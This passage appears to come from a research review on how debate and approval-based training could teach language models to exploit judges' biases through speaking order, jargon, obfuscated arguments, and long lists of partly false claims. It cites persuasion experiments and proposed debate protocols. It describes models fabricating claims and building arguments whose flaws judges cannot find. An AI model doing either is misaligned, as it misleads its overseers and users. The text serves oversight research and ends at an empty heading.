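If a developer tosses a coin to decide who speaks first, neither arguer gains from its position on average, but the toss still affects verdicts and so adds a modest amount of noise to the training signal. Suppose the better argument would win 60% of the time if order didn't matter, and the first speaker would win 61% of debates between equals. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the better argument wins 70% of the time when it goes first and 49% when it goes second, or 59.5% overall. Detecting that it is better would take about 10% more labels than if order didn't matter. If the first speaker won 71% of debates between equals, which matches the share in Liu and colleagues' unaltered debates, it would take about 45% more.

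Developers can reduce even this problem by showing each debate in one order to some judges and in the reverse order to others, or by adding a term for position to the reward model. Carro and colleagues prepared every debate in both orders. Varying the order within each question is safer than balancing it across a small set of questions, as the four detective stories show.

The coin toss doesn't stop an arguer from arranging its points to suit its position. Suppose it speaks first in a debate of two turns each, with one point of strength 0.4 and one of 0.2, against an opponent whose points each have strength 0.3. In the step-by-step model, opening with the strong point leaves the judge's belief at 0.41, and saving it for the second turn leaves the belief at 0.46. If the judge goes by first impressions, opening with the strong point would be better. Training would reward whichever order won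 more often, so the arguer doesn't need to be told which theory is right. The step-by-step model predicts that order makes no difference within a single uninterrupted answer, because all the points favour the same side.

Lagnado and Harvey (2008), as described by Wojciechowski and colleagues, found that when mock jurors learned that a later piece of evidence was unreliable, they also believed an earlier piece less, even if the two were unrelated. The effect depended on how close together the items came and whether they supported the same side. An arguer facing an opponent therefore has another reason to choose its points carefully, because if the opponent exposes a weak point, the judge could also lose belief in a strong one placed beside it.

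The four tests give different results for the three kinds of order effect.

| | Moves verdicts? | Can text deliver it? | Does the base model do it? | Does it survive an opponent or a coin toss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking first or last | Sometimes, in either direction | No, the rules decide | Doesn't apply | No |
| Placing the strongest point | Probably a little, if an opponent speaks in between | Yes | Yes, every argument has some arrangement | Yes, unless the rules bar new points late on |
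| Anchoring on a figure | Strongly for numerical answers, unclear for a choice between two | Yes | Yes, on questions that involve numbers | Partly, because an opponent can offer a rival figure |

A rival figure pulls the average back, but the law students' sentences suggest that this happens because some judges move toward the rival figure while others stay with the original number. With a single judge per debate, an extreme figure could therefore still sway the judge in many debates. If the arguer has no opponent, there is no rival figure to offset the extreme one.

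## Do judges defer to jargon and complexity?

Readers tend to believe a statement more when it is easy to read, so technical language should lower approval of an argument. But readers may also take difficulty as a sign of expertise and defer to a writer they can't follow. Experiments have found both reactions. A language model can make almost any argument more or less technical, and training on approval would push it towards whichever version its judges reward.

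### Long words that backfire

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced ordinary words in personal statements for graduate study in English with long synonyms from a thesaurus. Readers of the altered essays were less willing to admit the applicants. Swapping words mechanically can produce clumsy prose, so he also compared two published translations of a passage by Descartes. People who read the simpler translation thought the author was more intelligent.

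He attributed this to readers blaming the author when a text is hard to process. In another experiment, readers did not hold poor print against the author if they could see that the printer was low on toner. Readers might similarly excuse a difficult text if its subject is difficult.

Jargon can also make people resist a message. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues gave 650 people descriptions of emerging technologies. Those who read jargon found the text harder to process, resisted persuasion more, saw greater risks and were less willing to support the technology. But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) reports that using jargon did not lower a source's credibility or perceived expertise, although avoiding it made the source seem more honest and well-meaning.

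### Irrelevant science that impresses

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of their examples, the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why it happens.

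The brain scans raised ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 neuroscience experts. The experts liked the good explanations less with the extra material.

Väth and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the test. Over several years of lectures, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the example above. Adding neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation by about 0.55 points on a five-point scale and hardly changed the rating of the bad one. In a preregistered online study with all 18 of the original findings, 430 people gave 1,624 ratings. Here, neuroscience raised ratings among people with less education in the subject, and the benefit shrank as expertise grew. Unlike the original experimenters, Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that neuroscience helped bad explanations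 more than good ones.

Across 60 experiments, irrelevant neuroscience made laypeople judge material more favorably by an average of g = 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), though small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the literature. With eight outlying experiments excluded, it raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and perceived understanding by 0.28, but agreement with the material by only 0.09. This comparison was not planned in advance. By the conversion used for repetition, an effect of 0.28 gives the version with neuroscience a 58% chance of the higher rating, and an effect of 0.09 gives it 53%. Ideal training at β = 10 would then raise the share of answers containing irrelevant neuroscience from 10% to about 72% in the first case and 23% in the second. Rewarding a model for satisfying explanations would therefore encourage irrelevant neuroscience much more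 than rewarding it for changing beliefs.

Jargon can still sway judges when they compare two answers side by side. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) had 255 people choose between a good and a bad explanation. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, participants generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. An arguer that learned to add jargon to its weakest answers would create the same kind of comparison. A further experiment found that any reference to the brain worked as well as neuroscience jargon, so a writer can have the same effect without using hard words.

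Mathematics can impress people in a similar way. For *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson chose one of the two at random and added a sentence at the end presenting an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract.

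| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation, on a 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

If the differences in rating followed a bell curve, about 59% of participants would have rated the abstract with the equation higher. The share would be 62% among those with degrees in the humanities or social science and 47% among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics may have helped readers see that the equation was meaningless, but the groups could differ in other ways. Eriksson asked participants about the quality of the research, which they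 could rate highly without believing its conclusion.

### Filling a gap in the explanation

Oppenheimer replaced words in texts that already made sense, while Weisberg and colleagues got their clearest results by adding material to explanations that explained nothing. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo tested whether this difference accounts for the conflicting results, using nine experiments with 6,698 participants.

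One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. Some participants read a circular explanation, which was only that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A second version of it added that "charged leptons collide" and called the light electromagnetic waves. A third replaced the plain words with this jargon. Other participants read a complete explanation, with or without jargon, of how crushing sugar produces static electricity and how the candy absorbs the energy and releases it as light.

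| Change in average rating | Circular explanation | Complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, jargon added | +0.68 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction, jargon replaces plain words | +0.40 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility, jargon added | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.55 |
| Comprehensibility, jargon replaces plain words | −0.48 | −0.83 |

Readers found circular explanations more satisfying with jargon, even when they found the versions with jargon harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that laypeople notice the missing step in a plain circular explanation, but assume that jargon supplies it when the explanation contains some. Participants reported fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon, and in a statistical model this accounted for much of the gain in satisfaction. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also increased satisfaction, so readers weren't learning anything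 from the terms.

Jargon made the source seem more expert whether the explanation was circular or complete, but it raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular, so respect for the writer can't be the whole reason for the effect. Even with added jargon, the circular explanation averaged about 3.5, while other participants gave the complete explanation without jargon 4.4. An arguer with a real explanation should therefore state it plainly, since jargon helps mainly when the arguer has none. Someone defending a false claim may lack a real explanation more often, because the true causal story doesn't support the claim.

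Readers can partly correct this mistake by trying to explain the material themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo asked some participants to write their own explanation after reading one with jargon and one without. Before writing, participants rated the explanation with jargon about 1.1 points higher than the other. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.5 points. Trying to answer a follow-up question also reduced the gap. People who rate chatbot answers rarely have to explain them in their own words, though a developer could easily ask them to.

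Cruz and Lombrozo point out that a layperson can reasonably accept a technical term on trust, as standing for something that experts understand. This works as long as people who use the term usually know what it means. A language model can use the vocabulary of any field fluently whether or not its explanation is right, so technical terms are weaker evidence of a correct explanation when a model uses them.

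### Credentials and the judge's motives

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, studied the effect of jargon when it comes from someone with impressive credentials. They showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His expert witness had either a distinguished career at leading universities or a modest one, and testified in either technical or plain language. For instance, he referred to "hepatomegaly" in the technical version and liver disease in the plain one. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The defence expert always had strong credentials and used technical language.

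| Jurors who sided with the worker | Technical testimony | Plain testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Strong credentials | 91% | 64% |
| Modest credentials | 64% | 83% |

Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors relied on credentials when they couldn't follow the testimony, as persuasion theories from the 1980s predict. When the testimony was in technical language, jurors voted more often for the distinguished witness and less often for the one with modest credentials. If they are right, technical language would be a poor choice for someone arguing anonymously.

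The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because each group had only 12 to 16 jurors. The percentages for technical testimony correspond to about 11 of 12 and 10 of 16 jurors. An exact test on those numbers gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.18, not the 0.001 the paper reports. The jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs caused the illness followed the same pattern, which adds some support for the conclusion. NSF, the US science agency that funded the work, also described research led by Cooper in which an expert's pay and credentials swayed jurors more when the testimony was complex.

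In Cooper's example, the technical answer named the publisher of a study and the plain answer didn't, so the reference may be part of what impressed the jurors. A chatbot has no career to cite, but any model can mention credentialed sources in this way.

The effect of jargon also depends on the judge's motives. Huang and Wang (2024) varied the jargon in messages correcting misinformation about climate change. Jargon made the corrections more effective for readers who were asked to focus on accuracy, apparently because they processed the message more carefully and found it more credible. It made the corrections less effective for readers who were given no particular motive. Paid judges told to be accurate resemble the first group, while casual visitors to a voting site resemble the second. Telling judges to take care could therefore make them more receptive to jargon, which was helpful in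 this experiment because the technical message was true.

Technical material also persuades people more when they like the conclusion. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants found the neuroscience persuasive when the result fitted their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it did not. Jargon may therefore do more to strengthen sycophantic answers than to change a reader's mind.

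### A flaw that nobody can find

Someone who knows the subject can put jargon into plain words and show whether it adds anything. Doing so would show that the explanation of the candy is circular, for example. Complex reasoning is harder to simplify, because a long argument can be hard to check even when every sentence is clear.

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). They had been studying debates in which an arguer breaks a complicated claim into smaller ones and the opponent chooses one to dispute, so the judge needs to settle only that one. If the conclusion is false, either a smaller claim is false or the smaller claims don't establish the conclusion, so an honest opponent should be able to win by pointing to the mistake. They found that a dishonest arguer could sometimes build an argument whose mistake the honest opponent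 couldn't locate.

Suppose a dishonest arguer says that 8,051 is a prime number. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 89.7. The arguer divides the possible factors into nine ranges, from 2 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on up to 80 to 89, and says that none of them contains a factor. Only the last claim is false, because 8,051 is 83 times 97. Anyone with a calculator can find the mistake. But if the number has hundreds of digits and there are a million ranges, both the judge and the opponent may be unable to find it. The opponent can still know that the conclusion is false, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. But if the opponent has to choose one range to dispute, it will almost certainly choose one where the arguer is right.

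In this case the opponent could win by explaining the test instead. They can't do that if their knowledge is hard to put into words, like a doctor's sense from long experience that a diagnosis is wrong. They can then say only that the steps can't all be right. This objection is reasonable, because a hundred independent steps that are each 99% likely to be right have only a 37% chance of all being right. But a judge who rejected every long argument for this reason would also reject sound ones, and without checking each step, the judge may be unable to tell a valid hundred-step argument from an invalid one.

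Deference and obfuscation therefore need different remedies. Deference is a bias, and a judge can overcome it by learning the subject or asking what a term adds to the explanation. An obfuscated argument defeats even an unbiased judge, because nobody in the debate can supply the information needed to refute it. The arguer may not know where the flaw is either.

### Changing the rules of debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have proposed two ways to limit obfuscation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest arguer can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. The proof assumes that the honest arguer can write out its answer as a procedure of manageable length, and that a person could check any step. This excludes much of what a model might know from experience but be unable to explain in writing.

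*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relaxes this requirement. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example with nine ranges, an estimator who knew that exactly one contained a factor, but not which one, could give each claim a probability of 8/9. If the prover didn't know either, it could only pick a range at random and say that 8/9 was too low. It would be right about the range eight times in nine, as the estimator had predicted, so it would gain nothing on average. If the judge treated the claims as independent, their combined probability would be 35%, so the argument would no longer look convincing.

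The proof assumes that the honest side has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An argument that needs a thousand independent steps to be right is unstable. If each step is 99.99% likely to be right, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is 37% likely. Few judges could tell those two levels of certainty in a step apart. An argument supported by several separate lines of evidence can be stable, because one mistake doesn't overturn the conclusion. When a stable argument exists, the protocol lets an honest arguer win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

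The protocol therefore doesn't protect a true claim when the only known argument for it is a long, fragile chain of reasoning. A program can check such a chain if it is a formal mathematical proof, but no program can do this for most questions in history, medicine or policy. Both results also depend on the judge being right about the small claims at the end of the debate. A judge who defers to jargon in one of those claims could still give the wrong verdict.

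### What an arguer would gain

By the four tests, jargon is moderately useful for winning preference but weak for changing beliefs. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation made people more satisfied with it, but did much less to make them agree with it. Jargon is easy to use in text, and base models already use it. The annotators in Bharadwaj and colleagues' preference data slightly favoured answers that contained it. An opponent can ask what the jargon explains, or put it into plain words. When Liu and colleagues told a model to use jargon in the detective debates, the shift towards its side was 7.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −3.9 to 17.8).

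A model could learn to use jargon only when it has no good explanation, provided the reward model can detect from the text how complete an explanation is. A developer who measured only the average amount of jargon might miss this change.

Obfuscation passes the first test whenever a judge accepts long arguments that nobody has refuted. A model can obfuscate in text unless a word limit keeps its argument short, and base models already write long arguments that contain mistakes. The usual rules of debate don't let an opponent cancel the effect. The model doesn't need to intend to confuse anyone. Judges penalize the mistakes that they or the opponent find, so training on their verdicts makes those mistakes rarer, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes are ones nobody finds.

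## Why do more claims and more words persuade?

In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo compared a message containing nine arguments with one containing three. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, report that readers who seemed to rely on rules of thumb agreed more with the nine. According to *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, more arguments tend to persuade people with little at stake, while the effect on people who care about the outcome depends on how good the arguments are. Uninvolved readers apparently treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is reasonable because a strong case usually leaves more to say. But a language model can produce nine arguments for either side of almost any question in a few seconds.

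The early experiments don't all fit this account. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people either six arguments or two. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six. Those who expected to discuss something else went by how likable the writer was, and the number of arguments made no difference. Perhaps they didn't count the arguments because likability was an easier cue. The *Relationship* experiment made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on their final exam questions, and found no significant overall difference between nine arguments and three.

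Wood and colleagues varied the number of words instead. They had 120 psychology students read an interview in which a graduate student who was lukewarm about preserving the environment gave either three strong arguments or three weak ones. The long versions averaged about 160 words, and the short ones gave essentially the same information in about half as many. A week or two earlier, the students had listed what they knew about preservation and what they had done about it. The table shows their average opinion after reading, on a 15-point scale where higher numbers are closer to the speaker's view.

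| What the reader could recall | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| A lot | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Extra words moved the students who could recall little by about 1.5 points, and better arguments didn't move them at all. Students who could recall a lot responded to the quality of the arguments but not to their length. Each figure comes from only about ten students, and the difference between the groups in the effect of length was not statistically significant. Still, a lay judge of a specialist argument is in the same position as the students who could recall little.

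### Facts against other ways of persuading

The largest experiments on AI persuasion found that saying more persuades ordinary adults. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Some people took part more than once, so the paper's count of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 individuals. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

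The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, or to show that other people agreed. For *moral reframing*, the model had to tie the position to the person's own moral values. For *deep canvassing*, it had to draw out the person's views at length before arguing.

Facts and evidence worked best, shifting agreement by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction. The runner-up beat the plain instruction by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction, though the researchers note that people might be better at these than models are. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, also found that models swayed voters mainly with relevant facts and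 evidence, some of it inaccurate.

The factual instruction also produced the highest *claim count*, which is the number of checkable statements in a conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of agreement (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). Because the instructions were randomly assigned, they must have caused the differences in persuasion. The claims themselves may not have, because an instruction to use facts can change a reply in other ways too.

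### What a reward model picked

The second experiment came closer to training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a conversation would shift the person's belief, which made it a reward model for persuasion. At each turn, the arguing model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a method called best-of-N selection. The researchers did not instruct the reward model to look for claims.

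Selection added 2.32 points to the two open Llama models' baseline of 7.3, and it added 1.15 claims per conversation. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies' own finished models gained only 0.63 points on average. In the third experiment, where the reward model chose among 20 replies, they gained 0.80 points and 0.32 claims. The researchers suggest that these models' replies resemble one another more, which leaves fewer differences to select for.

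The extra claims explain little of the gain. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have favored something else that people respond to, or a more effective kind of claim. The researchers attribute 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions to claim count, and 75% for the companies' models, but some of those conditions explicitly told models to use facts. The evidence that making many claims helps models persuade is therefore strong when they are instructed to do it, but weaker when they would have to learn it through selection.

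When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the gain was 0.26 points and not statistically significant.

### The cost in accuracy

A model with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

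| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate share of claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to fabricate (largest Llama model) | −0.73, not significant | −2.5 |

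The instruction to use facts also lowered accuracy. With the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Because the model also made many more claims, people heard roughly 16 true claims per conversation instead of at most 8, and roughly 10 false ones instead of at most 2. In the conditions that the researchers predicted would persuade most, models shifted agreement by 15.9 points, made 22.5 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong.

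Falsehoods might cause the persuasion or only accompany it. The last row of the table suggests they only accompany it, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The comparison across conditions is more informative. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, more inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion.

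One plausible explanation is that by its twenty-fifth claim, a model has already used the facts it can state reliably. If so, a developer could penalize false claims without making the model much less persuasive, since true claims would persuade just as well. A reward for changing beliefs doesn't include this penalty. These experiments only involved picking among replies that a model had already drafted. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes, so it could push the model further towards fabrication.

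### Models against champion debaters

Saying more may also explain why models persuade better than people. In the 2026 contest between models and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about ten British policies. They instructed every model in the policy conversations to use facts. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted agreement, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further the models shifted it.

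| Human persuaders | Shift, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practiced against the model that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and could look up what the model would have written in their place. Still, no debater's estimated persuasive effect was above the models' average.

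The researchers then limited the models to about 55 words per reply and slowed their replies to about 92 seconds. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the unrestricted models had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the models lost their entire lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) and made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much.

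The restriction changed length, speed and claim count together, so it can't show which one mattered. Other comparisons suggest it was the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%, as expected if people also respond to false ones. In an analysis that included both claims and words, claims were the better predictor. But with only 13 averages, anything that rises with claim count would also predict persuasion well.

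The number of claims doesn't explain one comparison well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the coached debaters made between four and five. The slowed models made about 12 but were no more persuasive, so something besides the number of claims helped the debaters persuade.

A logarithmic relationship also means each additional claim adds less than the one before. The models gained 4.2 points by going from 12 claims to 37, or about 0.17 per claim. The gain was 0.30 per claim in the earlier experiments, where counts were mostly lower.

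### Three explanations

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade, but say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved readers seemed to do.

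Only the last of these explanations describes a bias in itself. Someone who learns ten relevant facts in favor of a policy has more reason to support it than someone who learns two. A person whose only objection was the cost is right to reconsider on hearing that the policy is cheap, even if the model made twenty other points first. In both cases, people are responding to the content of the claims. If the model used irrelevant claims instead, the effect would disappear, unless people were only counting the number of claims.

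Reasonable people can still reach the wrong verdict, because the claims may be false or one-sided. Suppose a judge treats each supporting fact as 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the arguer's side is right than if it is wrong. Ten such facts raise the judge's confidence from 50% to 86%. That is sensible if the facts come from a neutral source, but if the arguer could have found ten equally good facts for the other side, the judge should stay at 50%. Models assigned to a side at random are closer to this second kind of source, and a judge who forgets this will be too easily persuaded, even when weighing each fact rather than just counting them.

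Personalization, which in some versions included the person's own explanation of their opinion, added only 0.43 points on average in the 2025 experiments. This is some evidence against the idea that long lists persuade mainly because they contain the right argument for each person. If that were the main reason, a model that knew the person's views should have been able to find that argument sooner. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even without personalization, a model could learn the person's views during the conversation.

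The models led human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue, and still led by 5.4 points among people who knew more. This fits the counting explanation, since the readers swayed by length in Wood's experiment were the ones who knew little. It fits the first explanation equally well, because people who know less have more to learn.

People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. These results don't favor any of the three explanations, because under all of them a false claim that nobody checks works like a true one. A better test would add true but irrelevant claims, which should persuade only people who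 go by the number of claims.

### Does the effect last?

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo hold that changes of mind based on peripheral cues, such as the number of arguments, fade faster than those based on weighing the arguments. If language models persuade mainly because people count their claims, the changes of mind they produce should fade faster than those produced by human persuaders.

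Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people rate the same policies again 5 to 10 months later, with a median of 10 months. The models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 14% of the models' effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', but the intervals are too wide to show a real difference. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

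The decay matters less for training, because developers normally collect ratings immediately. A developer who wanted to reward only lasting persuasion could ask people again months later. But measuring an effect of 1.9 points instead of 12.9 with the same relative precision would take about 46 times as many conversations, assuming people's answers vary as much.

### Longer answers in chatbot votes

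People who compare chatbot answers tend to choose the longer one. In *RSI Arena*, a study of automated training, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant, and invited people at a conference and online to vote between the assistants' answers. Of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths, 72% went to the longer one. The share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

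Much of this probably reflects quality. A fifth of the lowest-rated assistant's answers were under 150 characters, and voters had good reason to want more. To separate length from quality, Huang and colleagues added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula alongside a rating for each assistant. They did this for two rounds of voting. Between the rounds, the agents trained their assistants further on the first round's votes. The table shows the bonus for an answer whose length advantage over its rival is one standard deviation above the average.

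| Votes | Bonus for length | Even vote becomes |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 54% |
| Second round | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 60% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.25 | 56% |

The first interval includes zero, so the first round of votes alone doesn't show that people like length for its own sake, but the second round suggests they do. The correction may also remove too much of the effect of length, since an assistant's own score already includes any advantage it gains by writing at length. List items had bonuses of 0.29 and 0.22 in the two rounds, so some of the appeal of long answers may come from their layout.

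Five of the ten assistants wrote longer answers after training on the votes. The assistant that had given so many short answers went from a median of 61 tokens (pieces of words) to 508, and its rating rose the most. But the top-rated assistant cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed at the top, so training on the votes didn't always make answers longer.

Other comparisons show a weaker preference for longer answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which covered answers in several languages, people slightly favored the longer answer, but less so when the gap exceeded 100 words. In *SocialArena* (2026), annotators judged role-playing by detailed criteria and justified each choice. They chose the longer answer only 51% of the time. *SocialArena* interprets this as a sign that its method controls the bias, but the median difference in length was only three tokens, so annotators had little difference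 to respond to.

Automatic judges may reward length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected a model judge's scores for length, and the resulting ranking of chatbots agreed better with human votes (a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94). A model trained on an automatic judge's scores could therefore learn to write more than people want.

### Would anyone sit through it?

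Nine minutes with a chatbot can shift someone's opinion by ten points, yet chatbots haven't visibly transformed public opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* suggests why large effects in a survey might not carry over to everyday life. Long conversations full of facts persuade best, but it isn't clear that many people would choose to have them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more.

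This objection is much weaker for a judge who is paid to read. Such a judge doesn't have to be interested in the subject, and gives a verdict soon after reading, as the participants in these experiments did. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have left after two turns with their full fee, but they stayed for seven on average. The experiments may therefore be a better guide to training than to elections. A judge with hundreds of answers to judge might read less carefully, but that would make counting more likely.

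The objection does apply after training. A model that learns from paid readers to pack its replies with claims may bore users, who are free to stop reading. If developers train on their own users' votes, the votes would reflect some of that boredom, but only among users who stayed long enough to vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used donations to test indirectly whether participants had only said what the researchers seemed to want to hear. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, increased donations by about 7 pence. The models had changed more than survey answers, though the stakes were tiny and neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

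### What training could do with volume

When the reward is a change of belief, claim count passes the first of the four tests, which is whether a cue moves verdicts. For preference votes, the result depends on which estimate of the length bonus is right. If the cue in the earlier worked example is an answer with that length advantage, ideal training at β = 10 would raise its frequency from 10% to 38% with the first round's bonus and to 85% with the second's. For approval of a single answer, the figure is probably closer to 85% than to 38%, since Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted longer explanations more without getting better at telling right answers from wrong.

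Text makes it easy to present many claims, and a word limit is the obvious defense. The limit in the debating experiment was combined with a delay, so its separate effect is unknown, but it must have made the models drop some claims. The models also adapted by fitting more claims into fewer words. Judging by average reply lengths and numbers of turns, they made about one claim every 30 words under the limit and delay, compared with one every 50 when they could write freely. A word limit therefore reduces claims proportionally less than it reduces words, and it also cuts evidence that an honest arguer needs.

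Base models already make checkable claims whenever they discuss facts, so training can reinforce this behavior. Training can also increase this cue further than most others. Once a model has removed all its hedges, it can't sound any less hesitant, but it can nearly always add another claim until it runs out of facts it knows or the judge loses patience.

Participants in both sets of political experiments heard only one side. An opponent that writes just as fast can make as many claims, which would remove any advantage from making more of them. Answering false claims is harder, because one can take a single sentence to make and several to refute. Under an equal word limit, an honest opponent may have to leave most of a long list unanswered, and a judge might take that silence as agreement.

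## What have models trained on human approval learned?

In the political persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. Ordinary training on approval includes no such instruction, so it better shows what a model learns without being told to. A good test is to compare a model before and after this training on questions with known answers, and check whether people accept more of its wrong answers afterwards.

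### Judges who accept more wrong answers

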